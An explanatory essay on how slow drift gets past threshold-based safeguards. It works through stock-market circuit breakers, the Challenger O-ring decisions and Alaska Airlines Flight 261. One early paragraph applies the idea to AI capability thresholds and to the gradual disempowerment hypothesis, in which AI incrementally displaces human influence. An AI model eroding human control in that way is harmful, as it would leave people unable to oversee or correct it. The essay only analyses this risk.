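# Creeping Crises and Drift into Failure: What Threshold-Based Safeguards Miss

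## How threshold-based safeguards work and why slow change can pass them

A threshold-based safeguard triggers an alarm or action chosen in advance when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. For example, a relief valve opens, a reactor shuts down or a stock exchange stops trading. Engineers, doctors, bankers and regulators all rely on such safeguards, which usually work. They are weaker against slow change, because a hazard that grows in steps too small to stand out individually can do great damage before it reaches any limit, and sometimes it never reaches one. Such sustained, stepwise change is usually called drift.

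An organization drifts into failure when it moves toward an accident through many small adaptations, each of which looked reasonable to the people who made it. Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. A creeping crisis affects a whole society. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, gives early signs, receives uneven attention and meets an insufficient response from the authorities. Its examples include antibiotic resistance and climate change.

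Public bodies usually separate risk management, which deals in probabilities and inspections, from crisis management, which deals in emergencies. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, argue that slow threats fall between the two. Risk managers find them too vague to assess, and crisis managers turn them away because they have not yet reached the threshold for a crisis.

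People have raised the same worry about artificial intelligence. Some developers have promised stronger safeguards once their systems reach a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI incrementally replaces them, perhaps without any single step large enough to cause alarm.

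Limits still have advantages. Two people who read the same gauge will agree on whether the reading has passed the limit. Comparing two numbers is also fast and takes little computation, so a computer can do it continuously. And people can agree on a response before an emergency starts. The presidential task force that Nicholas Brady led after the stock-market crash of October 1987 stressed this last point. Trading had broken down in places during the crash, and the task force described these breakdowns as improvised circuit breakers. It considered it "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance", according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and trading firms.

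### Levels, deviations and events

Safeguards differ in what they compare. Write x(t) for the value that someone measures at time t.

A **level threshold** is a fixed limit L on the value itself. The alarm sounds when

x(t) ≥ L

or, where low values are the dangerous ones, when x(t) ≤ L. A boiler's maximum pressure is a level threshold.

A **deviation alarm** depends on how far the value has moved from a reference value, the baseline b(t). It sounds when

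|x(t) − b(t)| > d

where d is the largest departure the designer will tolerate. The baseline is fixed if it stays put, and moving if someone updates it from recent data. US exchanges apply a deviation alarm with a moving baseline to individual shares. According to the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, they set a price band around the share's average price over the preceding five minutes, 5 percent either way for some shares and wider for others. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

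An **event trigger** responds to an occurrence of a specified kind. If n(t) is the number of such events since the last check, the rule is to act when

n(t) ≥ 1.

*Pilot Program for Market-Wide Circuit Breakers in Rule 7.12* (2022), an order of the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires exchanges to deliver an analysis within six months of any market-wide trading halt, no matter how far prices fell beyond the limit.

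### Noise and the price of a false alarm

Measurements vary even when nothing is wrong, because instruments have errors and the things they measure fluctuate. This random variation, called noise, will sometimes push a reading past a tight limit and set off a false alarm. A wider limit produces fewer false alarms but lets more real hazards go undetected.

The trade-off can be calculated for a textbook case in which readings are independent and follow a bell curve around their normal level. The alarm sounds when a reading is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above or below normal. Suppose the true level then shifts by one standard deviation and stays there. The average run length, which is the average number of readings before the alarm sounds, is as follows.

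| Limit, in standard deviations | Average run length when nothing is wrong | Average run length after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 readings | 6 readings |
| 3 | 370 readings | 44 readings |
| 4 | about 15,800 readings | about 740 readings |

With one reading a day, the narrowest limit gives a false alarm about every three weeks, and most operators would soon start ignoring it. The widest gives one about every 43 years, but takes two years on average to detect a modest, lasting shift. A large sudden jump, say of six standard deviations, would almost certainly trip any of the three limits on the first reading. Designers who care mainly about sudden jumps therefore have good reason to choose a wide limit, even though it detects small changes slowly.

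Stock market returns do not follow a bell curve, so regulators have to use history to judge which declines are extraordinary. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell at least 7 percent below its previous close.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares when prices fall far enough in a day. Their false alarms, missed alarms and revised limits are well documented.

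On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6 percent. The following year the exchanges agreed to halt trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close and for two hours if it fell 400. Those drops equaled 12 and 19 percent at the time. But the point limits stayed the same as share prices rose, so by late 1996 a drop of only 4.1 percent would have triggered the first halt, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. In January 1997 the SEC approved higher limits of 350 and 550 points, about 5.4 and 8.5 percent.

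The circuit breakers tripped for the first time on October 27, 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. Prices fell quickly after the reopening, reached the 550-point limit at 3:30, and the market shut for the day. SEC staff concluded in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) that the first limit had been far too low. The Dow was down 4.54 percent at the first halt, a level it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little sign that buyers had disappeared. They also suspected that fear of the second halt sped up selling in the 24 minutes before it, which would mean the breakers added to the fall they were meant to contain.

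In April 1998 the exchanges widened the limits to 10, 20 and 30 percent. These limits proved too wide in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 percent, most of it within minutes, and then rebounded. Trading was not halted because the fall did not reach 10 percent. Connault (2020), in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*, reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. In 2012 the SEC approved narrower limits, which are still in force. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt can begin after 3:25 p.m. If the index falls 20 percent at any hour, the market closes for the day.

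The current limits met their first real test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The 7 percent limit tripped four times in ten days, at the times that the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recorded:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
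| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The safeguard worked well mechanically, as more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly and resumed in good order. It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group thought they had. The SEC looked at the same study and judged the evidence on volatility inconclusive, though it saw no harm either. The SEC's reading seems safer, since nobody can observe the same four days without a halt.

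Critics have also long objected that traders who see prices nearing a limit will rush to sell before trading halts, pushing prices towards the limit. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports that China dropped its circuit breaker within days, after it had halted trading twice, and that some analysts blamed it for deepening the fall. The Working Group found no such effect in March 2020. On all four days, prices kept falling after the halt and settled at levels with no obvious relation to 7 or 13 percent. Four days is a small sample, and the group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent limit, which the market had not come near.

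Even a fast alarm can go off late if its measurement is out of date. On March 9 the index was still using the previous day's price for every share that had not yet traded that morning. Connault estimates that an index of current prices would have tripped the breaker at 9:30:01, over four minutes before the official index did.

### A fall of 1 percent a day

Now take a market that falls by 1 percent every day for 50 trading days. The first day leaves 99 percent of the starting value, the second leaves 99 percent of that, and so on. After 50 days the remaining share is

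0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

and investors have lost about 39.5 percent. On no day did the fall come anywhere near 7 percent. The market-wide breaker stays silent throughout, because each morning the exchanges start counting again from the last close. A steeper slide would pass as well: at 6.9 percent a day the market would lose half its value in ten days without a halt.

Real markets never fall so evenly, but share prices sank from 2007 into 2009, during the global financial crisis, without once tripping the market-wide breakers. The SEC stated in September 2011 that the breakers had tripped on only one day since 1988, in 1997. A news report by Ponczek and Hajric (2020), *Market-wide stock trading halts 15 minutes after S&P 500 falls 7%*, instead dates the last halt before 2020 to December 2008. The regulator's own record deserves more weight, and both Connault and the Working Group's history agree with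 it.

The lack of a trading halt in those years does not prove that every daily fall was small, though. The first limit was then 10 percent and stopped applying at 2:30 in the afternoon. A drop of 8 or 9 percent would not have triggered a halt, and one in 2010 did not. Either the wide limits or the slow decline could explain why the breakers never halted trading.

The circuit breakers worked as intended when they did not trip, because the exchanges built them to interrupt panics. In 1998 the SEC described their purpose as shutting markets only in "a severe one-day decline of historic proportions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. The regulator's staff were worried about a fall so abrupt that buyers vanish and markets close one by one in disorder. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening. In a decline that lasts 17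 months they have had plenty of time, and lower prices may simply reflect worse news about the companies. Stopping trading would not make the companies worth more, and the SEC said in testimony that "markets operate best when they are open". But a circuit breaker that hasn't tripped is not evidence that the market, or the economy behind it, is in good health.

### Three ways past the limit

Slow change can get past a safeguard because the value stays below the limit, because somebody moves the limit, or because the baseline shifts with the value. The remedy depends on which of these is happening.

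**The value stays below the limit.** Suppose a plant must shut down if a pipe leaks more than one litre a minute. A steady leak of 0.9 litres a minute would never break the rule, but would spill about 473,000 litres in a year. The limit may be sensible as a guard against a burst pipe, but it applies to the rate of leakage, while the damage depends on the total. Lowering it to half a litre would still let a leak of 0.4 litres a minute continue indefinitely, and if the limit is set too low, noise in the flow meter will cause needless shutdowns. Catching this sort of harm requires adding up the small amounts over time.

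**Somebody moves the limit.** The exchanges changed their limits in 1997, 1998 and 2012. They did so openly, with published reasons, and once made the limits stricter, so this is a fair example of how to revise a limit. It also shows why revising one is risky. The argument in 1998 was that the limit had been reached when nothing terrible was happening, so it must be too low. That is sometimes true, but an organization drifting toward an accident can make the same argument after every harmless warning and loosen its limit each time. The 1998 decision was respectable because the SEC's staff also checked how often such falls had occurred since 1945 and whether buyers were still there.

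A limit can also become tighter or looser while its number stays the same. The 250-point limit of 1988 tightened from 12 percent of the Dow to 4.1 percent because the Dow rose, without anyone deciding to change it. The next set of rules could loosen as the market fell. From 1998 the exchanges converted their percentage limits into points once a quarter, using the Dow's average over the previous month, according to the SEC's *Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2012). If that average was 10,000, the first limit of 10 percent became 1,000 points. If the Dow then slid to 8,000 before the quarter ended, a halt would have required a one-day fall of 12.5 percent.

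**The baseline follows the value.** The breaker is a deviation alarm on the index, and its baseline is the previous day's close. That close already reflects all the earlier losses, so the slide of 1 percent a day does not trigger the breaker. The five-minute band on single shares works the same way over a shorter period. A share that fell steadily by 1 percent a minute would lose about 45 percent of its value in an hour, yet it would stay only about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, well inside a 5 percent band.

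If the exchanges had instead measured the slide from a fixed baseline, the close before it began, the total loss would have passed 7 percent on the eighth day. But nobody knows in advance when a slide will begin. A fixed baseline also goes out of date. If the index doubles after the baseline is set, a later crash of 40 percent still leaves it 20 percent above the baseline, and an alarm for falls below that value does not go off. Designers use moving baselines because conditions change and yesterday's normal is often the best guide to today's. But a slow loss moves the baseline down with it, so the lower level comes to count as normal.

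One way to look for all of these problems is periodic reassessment, which means reviewing a safeguard on set dates whether or not an alarm has sounded. When the SEC raised the breakers' limits in 1997, it spoke of revisiting them at least once a year, and its staff asked for regular re-examination in a 1998 analysis. Under the SEC's 2022 order, by contrast, most design reviews depend on a sharp market fall, the same kind of event that trips the breakers. The exchanges must review the design after a halt, after a market decline of 5 percent, or when one of them changes its reopening procedures. They must also test the machinery every year.

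## Challenger's O-rings and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after take-off on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. For years engineers had found gas damage on the O-rings, the rubber seals in these joints, and NASA had kept flying the shuttles. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of this case, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

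Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. At the field joints, which crews closed at the launch site, two O-rings sat one behind the other with heat-resistant putty in front of them. A similar joint held the nozzle. The primary ring had to seal the gap as the motor lit, and the secondary ring was a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

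In 1977, before the shuttle had flown, Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water, and the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of closing. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the basic design stayed the same.

In 1980 NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R, which meant its failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed. According to the same document, though, nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. In December 1982 Marshall changed the classification to Criticality 1, which meant the joint had no backup. NASA's rules required the joint to survive a single failure, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Managers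 still talked as if the joint had two working seals.

### How erosion became acceptable

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, burned 0.053 inch off a primary O-ring. Nobody mentioned this erosion at the readiness reviews for the third flight. Reviewers did not discuss erosion seriously until after the tenth flight, in February 1984.

Thiokol attributed the erosion to small holes in the putty that focused jets of hot gas on the ring. It calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. In March 1984, reviewers accepted further erosion on this basis. The margin between the worst predicted damage and the damage a ring had survived was 0.005 inch, or about 5.5 percent.

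NASA's leak check was making some of the holes in the putty. Technicians forced air between the two rings to make sure they sealed, and they had raised the pressure so that putty could not hide a faulty ring. The nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100, and 88 percent at 200.

The Rogers Commission traced what reviewers heard after each flight. The depths below are the worst on each flight, in inches.

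| Flight | Launch | Field joints | Nozzle joints | What later reviews heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nov. 1981 | 0.053 | none | nothing at the next reviews |
| 10 | Feb. 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "acceptable" |
| 11 | Apr. 1984 | heat only | 0.034 | nothing at the top-level review |
| 12 | Aug. 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | "allowable" |
| 15 | Jan. 1985 | 0.038 | soot only | "acceptable risk" |
| 16 | Apr. 12, 1985 | none | 0.068 | nothing |
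| 17 | Apr. 29, 1985 | none | 0.171 | "closed" |
| 18 | June 1985 | none | 0.023 | nothing |
| 20 | Aug. 1985 | none | 0.064 | "within experience base" |
| 22 | Oct. 1985 | soot only | 0.075 | "within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | Nov. 1985 | none | 0.039 | no anomalies |
| 24 | Jan. 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | no anomalies |

The first erosion measured in the field joints, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger, remained the deepest until the accident. Every reading was well under 0.090 inch, so those joints would never have triggered a level threshold set at that depth. But over the same years reviewers accepted more and more kinds of damage, starting with erosion of a primary ring, then soot blown past it, then heat on the secondary ring, and finally erosion of the secondary ring.

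### The launch constraint of 1985

On June 25, 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from the 17th flight. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary O-ring had held but had also eroded by 0.032 inch.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser practice to the Commission, in which a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the readiness review and showing that it fell within the "experience base". He waived the O-ring constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's.

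He also attributed the 0.171 inch of erosion to the old leak check, which at 100 pounds per square inch had let putty mask a bad ring, and said a check at 200 would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why anyone still trusted the erosion analysis for the field joints when the analysis for the nozzle joints had turned out so wrong. Mulloy answered that the field joints already got the stronger check, which addressed one way a ring could fail to seal but hardly defended the analysis.

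The experience base was a moving baseline. Once an O-ring had lost 0.171 inch and the shuttle had returned safely, later losses of 0.064 and 0.075 inch fell within that experience, although both were deeper than any before April 1985.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though no redesign was ready. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, an entry Mulloy called an error.

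### Vaughan's explanation

In Vaughan's account, the same sequence kept repeating. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analyzed it, and found a reason to tolerate it. The shuttle then flew and returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, so they widened their idea of acceptable risk to include the damage. They then judged the next surprise against this wider standard. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan calling the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

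The weak link is the safe flight. It is evidence, but not much. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would be

(1 − 0.04)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

so a program that dangerous would still have had a clean record more than a third of the time.

Vaughan did not think the engineers' habits would have lasted on their own. The culture of production and structural secrecy sustained them, according to a passage in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*.

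The culture of production is Vaughan's term for a workplace where pressure over money and schedules is so ordinary that people stop noticing it. In such a workplace, she writes in a line quoted by SuperSummary, "cost/schedule/safety compromises were normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". NASA wanted to reach 24 flights a year and managed nine in 1985. Even at that rate, inspections fell behind, and NASA launched the 18th flight before Thiokol found the damage from the 17th. Few people worked on the redesign. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began an October 1985 report on it with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work.

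Structural secrecy can occur without anyone hiding anything. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes it as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) emphasizes knowledge scattered among silos. After the January 1985 flight, for example, Thiokol concluded in an 18-page analysis that cold had made it more likely for gas to get past the rings. By the time the matter reached the top-level review, it had been cut to one page that did not mention temperature. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no anomaly reports upward. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers.

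This can't be the whole explanation, though. Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion in August 1985 and recommended continuing to fly. The Commission later judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

### The flights without damage

On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers tried to stop the launch because of the cold. The coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, had launched with its O-rings at 53°F and had the worst leakage of soot past them. Challenger's O-rings would be at about 31°F.

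Cold rubber springs back slowly. In bench tests that Thiokol reported in 1985, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. In a real motor, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only in roughly the first sixth of a second.

The flight record appeared to tell against the engineers. Somebody on the conference call pointed out that soot had got past the rings on a flight at 75°F too. The managers were comparing only the flights with damage, and the seven with field-joint damage had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which shows no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage, every one of which had launched at 66°F or above. The Commission's full comparison came out like this:

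| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The boosters from one warm flight were lost at sea and could not be inspected, so the second row is really 3 out of 19. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the Commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. The stronger leak check is another possible explanation, since all four cold flights had it, but 11 of the warm flights had it too, and only two of those had field-joint damage. The nozzle joints show a weaker pattern, and if they are counted as well, 10 of the 19 warm flights had some damage.

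The Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have shown the connection between low temperature and O-ring damage, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. Such an analysis would not have required new data or advanced statistics.

### Wrongdoing or conformity

That evening, Thiokol first recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, could not quantify the danger when asked.

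Thiokol then left the call for half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol rejoined the call to say so. Lund testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

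The Commission blamed the managers. It found that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The press told a harsher version, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes this as the conventional account that Vaughan set out to refute.

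Vaughan first looked for misconduct, which she defined as requiring rule violations. She came to think the controversial decisions were normal by the standards of people inside NASA. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, had compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison because a roulette player knows there is a bullet in the gun, while the people at NASA believed their analysis.

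Much of the evidence supports Vaughan. The engineers had taken part in the earlier acceptances, and even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. But not everyone followed the rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and Marshall did not report them. Mulloy's idea of a constraint was also weaker than the written definition. Vaughan's theory explains 1984 and early 1985 better than it explains the evening before the launch, when the people who knew the joint best asked for the old caution and their managers overruled them. Even then, the managers could tell themselves they were following custom, since NASA expected numbers and Boisjoly had none.

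### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the wing, as it had on earlier flights without causing a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the organization had "tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification". In its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, the board said the accident was probably not a random event and attributed it partly to NASA's history and culture.

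The likeness to Challenger is strong, but the board's report is not fully independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. Vaughan largely wrote its chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Still, the same agency accepted repeated damage to a different part of the shuttle 17 years after the first disaster, which is difficult to blame on a few bad managers in 1986.

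### When is it right to relax a limit?

NASA could not have kept every original limit, because some early limits are guesses and testing shows that a few are too strict. Thiokol learned that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inch missing. The March 1984 acceptance was based on a proposed cause, a predicted maximum and a laboratory test, and in that respect it resembles the SEC's 1998 decision to widen the circuit breakers. The margin was thin and the backup doubtful, but a reviewer who saw only that decision might reasonably have approved it.

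By the summer of 1985, this defense no longer held. A ring had eroded by 0.171 inch, against a predicted maximum of 0.090, but NASA attributed the failed prediction to a special cause and kept flying. NASA was also relying on tests run under the wrong conditions. Most tests of damaged rings were done at ordinary temperatures, and the few cold tests that Mulloy cited on the evening before the launch did not use a real joint. The tests therefore provided little evidence of how a stiff ring would behave in an opening gap at 31°F.

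To judge whether an organization was right to relax a limit, it helps to ask whether the evidence could have gone against the change, and whether anyone would have acted if it had. The number of times the organization has relaxed a limit is a poor guide. An organization can make these questions easier to answer by writing down, when it relaxes a limit, which result would make it restore the old one. NASA's maximum of 0.090 inch was an obvious choice for such a result, but when a ring eroded past it, NASA canceled no launches.

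## Alaska Airlines Flight 261 and the theory of drift into failure

On January 31, 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific Ocean off California, killing everyone on board. The threads of a nut in the jet's tail had worn so thin that they tore off. Between 1987 and 1996, the airline had extended the time between greasings of this part from 500 flight hours to about 2,550, and it had nearly doubled the time between checks for wear. Sidney Dekker, the safety researcher who popularized the phrase "drift into failure", uses the crash as a main example.

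The nut was part of the jackscrew assembly, which tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that helps point the nose up or down. A motor turns a long screw inside the bronze nut, whose softer threads slowly wear away. Grease slows the wear. Every few years mechanics measure the end play, which is how far the screw can move up and down inside the nut, because worn threads leave a wider gap. On the MD-80 series, which included this airplane, nothing else could hold the stabilizer once the threads were gone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, listed this lack of a fail-safe as a contributing factor.

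### How the intervals grew

In 1964, the aircraft's designer, Douglas, specified greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). Douglas's first maintenance plans for airlines called for greasing every 600 to 900 hours, and in 1996 the manufacturer raised its figure to 3,600. Alaska changed its own intervals several times, with oversight from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

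| Date | Greasing every | Wear check every | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar. 1985 | 700 hours | 5,000 hours | FAA approved the maintenance program |
| Mar. 1987 | 500 hours | no change | no details |
| July 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months, about 6,400 hours | FAA approval; justification unknown |
| Feb. 1991 | 1,200 hours | no change | FAA approval; justification unknown |
| Dec. 1994 | 1,600 hours | no change | FAA approval; justification unknown |
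| Apr. 1996 | no change | 30 months, about 9,550 hours | FAA approval, based on records of five airplanes |
| July 1996 | 8 months, about 2,550 hours | no change | FAA inspector accepted it; Alaska cited the manufacturer's 3,600 hours |
| Apr. 2000 | 650 hours | 2,000 hours | FAA orders after the crash |

After the first doubling, the increases in the greasing interval were 20, 33 and 59 percent. They multiply:

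500 × 2 × 1.2 × 1.33 × 1.59 ≈ 2,550

If the FAA had forbidden extending an interval by more than 60 percent of the previous one, only the 1988 extension would have broken the rule. Comparing each interval with a fixed baseline would have been more useful, since every interval from 1988 on was longer than 900 hours, the top of Douglas's early range.

Some of the growth happened without anyone choosing it. In 1996 the interval between wear checks went from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15 percent. Alaska was also flying its airplanes more, so the flight hours between checks rose by about 49 percent. The nut wears with use, but Alaska was the only US airline that set no maximum in flight hours for either task.

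The record only partly supports the view that Alaska and the FAA judged each extension of the greasing interval against the previous interval and forgot the original one. The NTSB could not determine what justification, if any, Alaska had offered for greasing less often in 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1996 Alaska compared its new interval of 2,550 hours with the manufacturer's 3,600, which made its own look cautious. But the industry review that had raised the manufacturer's interval to 3,600 hours had not considered the earlier 600 to 900, and design engineers at Boeing, which had since taken over the aircraft, did not know about the change.

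The wear check was part of the C check, a large periodic inspection, and Alaska lengthened the interval for the whole inspection at once. To justify this in 1996, it reviewed the problems found in earlier C checks on five of its roughly 40 airplanes, but it did not study the wear check separately. The NTSB thought that Alaska and the FAA had apparently treated the lack of past jackscrew trouble as sufficient justification. NASA had made the same weak inference from safe flights about its O-rings. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that acting chairwoman Carol Carmody said at the board's final meeting that the FAA had "failed miserably".

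### The limit of 0.040 inch

Douglas originally expected a jackscrew to last 30,000 flight hours and to have 0.0265 inch of end play by then. It recommended no regular wear checks. Soon after the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, entered service, airlines reported six jackscrews wearing about six or seven times faster than the predicted 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours. Douglas hardened the screws, introduced the end play check and set a limit of 0.040 inch, after establishing that this much play would not cause dangerous tail vibration or other structural problems. The limit was looser than the original expectation, but it had an engineering basis and was well below the roughly 0.133 inch at which the NTSB assumed the threads on Flight 261 gave way.

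On September 27, 1997, a mechanic and an inspector at Alaska's base in Oakland measured the accident airplane's end play at exactly 0.040 inch and wrote an instruction to replace the nut. The rules required replacement only above 0.040 inch, but the inspector was thinking about the next two years and later asked investigators, "How much further do you have to go before you're out of limits?"

The airplane was scheduled to leave on September 30. Alaska kept no spare jackscrews in stock, and the repair instruction cited an engineering order for a different aircraft model. The night shift's notes for September 29 include "continue parts ordering (PANIC)" and a warning that the scheduled departure looked doubtful. On the following night shift, the lead mechanic crossed out the replacement and ordered a new measurement. Five measurements in a row gave 0.033 inch, and the airplane left at 3 a.m.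 on October 2.

The lead mechanic told investigators that his colleagues should never have written up the problem because 0.040 inch was within the limit, which was correct. Nobody knows which measurement was more accurate. The NTSB judged the check unreliable when mechanics did it with the jackscrew still on the airplane, and the tools Alaska made for the check sometimes gave readings up to about 0.005 inch too low. Investigators could not test the tool used in 1997 because it was no longer serviceable, and Alaska maintained that Douglas had made it.

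Even the lower reading did not fit the schedule. At the normal rate of wear, a nut with 0.033 inch of play would have reached

0.033 + 9.55 × 0.001 ≈ 0.043 inch

by the next check, 9,550 hours later. That is over the limit, though not dangerous. What actually happened was much worse. The nut wore at an average of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, twelve times the normal rate, because it had no effective grease. At a constant rate it would have passed 0.040 inch within 600 hours, and then it flew for over 8,000 more. The NTSB doubted that the rate was constant, so the real date is unknown. But the nut did cross its limit, probably long before the crash, and nobody was due to measure it again until March 2000. On the manufacturer's schedule a check would have fallen due at least 1,800 flight hours before the accident.

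Replacing the nut in 1997 might have saved the airplane. A new nut has about 0.007 inch of play, and the same amount of wear would have brought it to roughly 0.107 inch by the end of January 2000. That is still below the assumed breaking point, and a check was due in March.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Three years before the crash, the Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen described a general mechanism that could produce such a history, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within a space of possible ways to do the job, which has three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organization, crossing the second makes the workload more than people will accept, and crossing the third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, can lead to an accident.

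Within this space people constantly change the order of tasks, skip a step or borrow a tool. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random jostling of gas molecules. But management pushes work toward efficiency and away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move work toward the third boundary.

A little arithmetic, which is not in Rasmussen's paper, shows why this drift is hard to see at first. Suppose each change shifts the organization toward the boundary by p on average, with random variation of size s. After n independent changes the pressure has moved it by np, while the random part has typically moved it by s√n. The drift becomes the larger of the two once

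n > (s/p)²

If the variation is ten times the average push, that takes 100 changes. Any single change would look like almost nothing but noise.

Rasmussen's diagram also includes safety campaigns, which push back against the drift, and a margin between the perceived boundary and the real one. He didn't expect much from campaigns, because they work only while someone sustains them. Wider margins also tend to disappear as people adapt to them.

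The real boundary is hard to see partly because of good engineering. Designers of hazardous systems use several layers of defense so that one failure does no harm, which means a person who weakens one layer sees no consequence. How far that layer can safely be weakened also depends on what other people have done to the other layers, often in another department or company. Rasmussen's example was the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment weight, truck companies had routinely overloaded their trucks, managers had pressed for time, and the berth required a different docking procedure. The people involved were each solving a local problem, and none of them could see how little margin was left.

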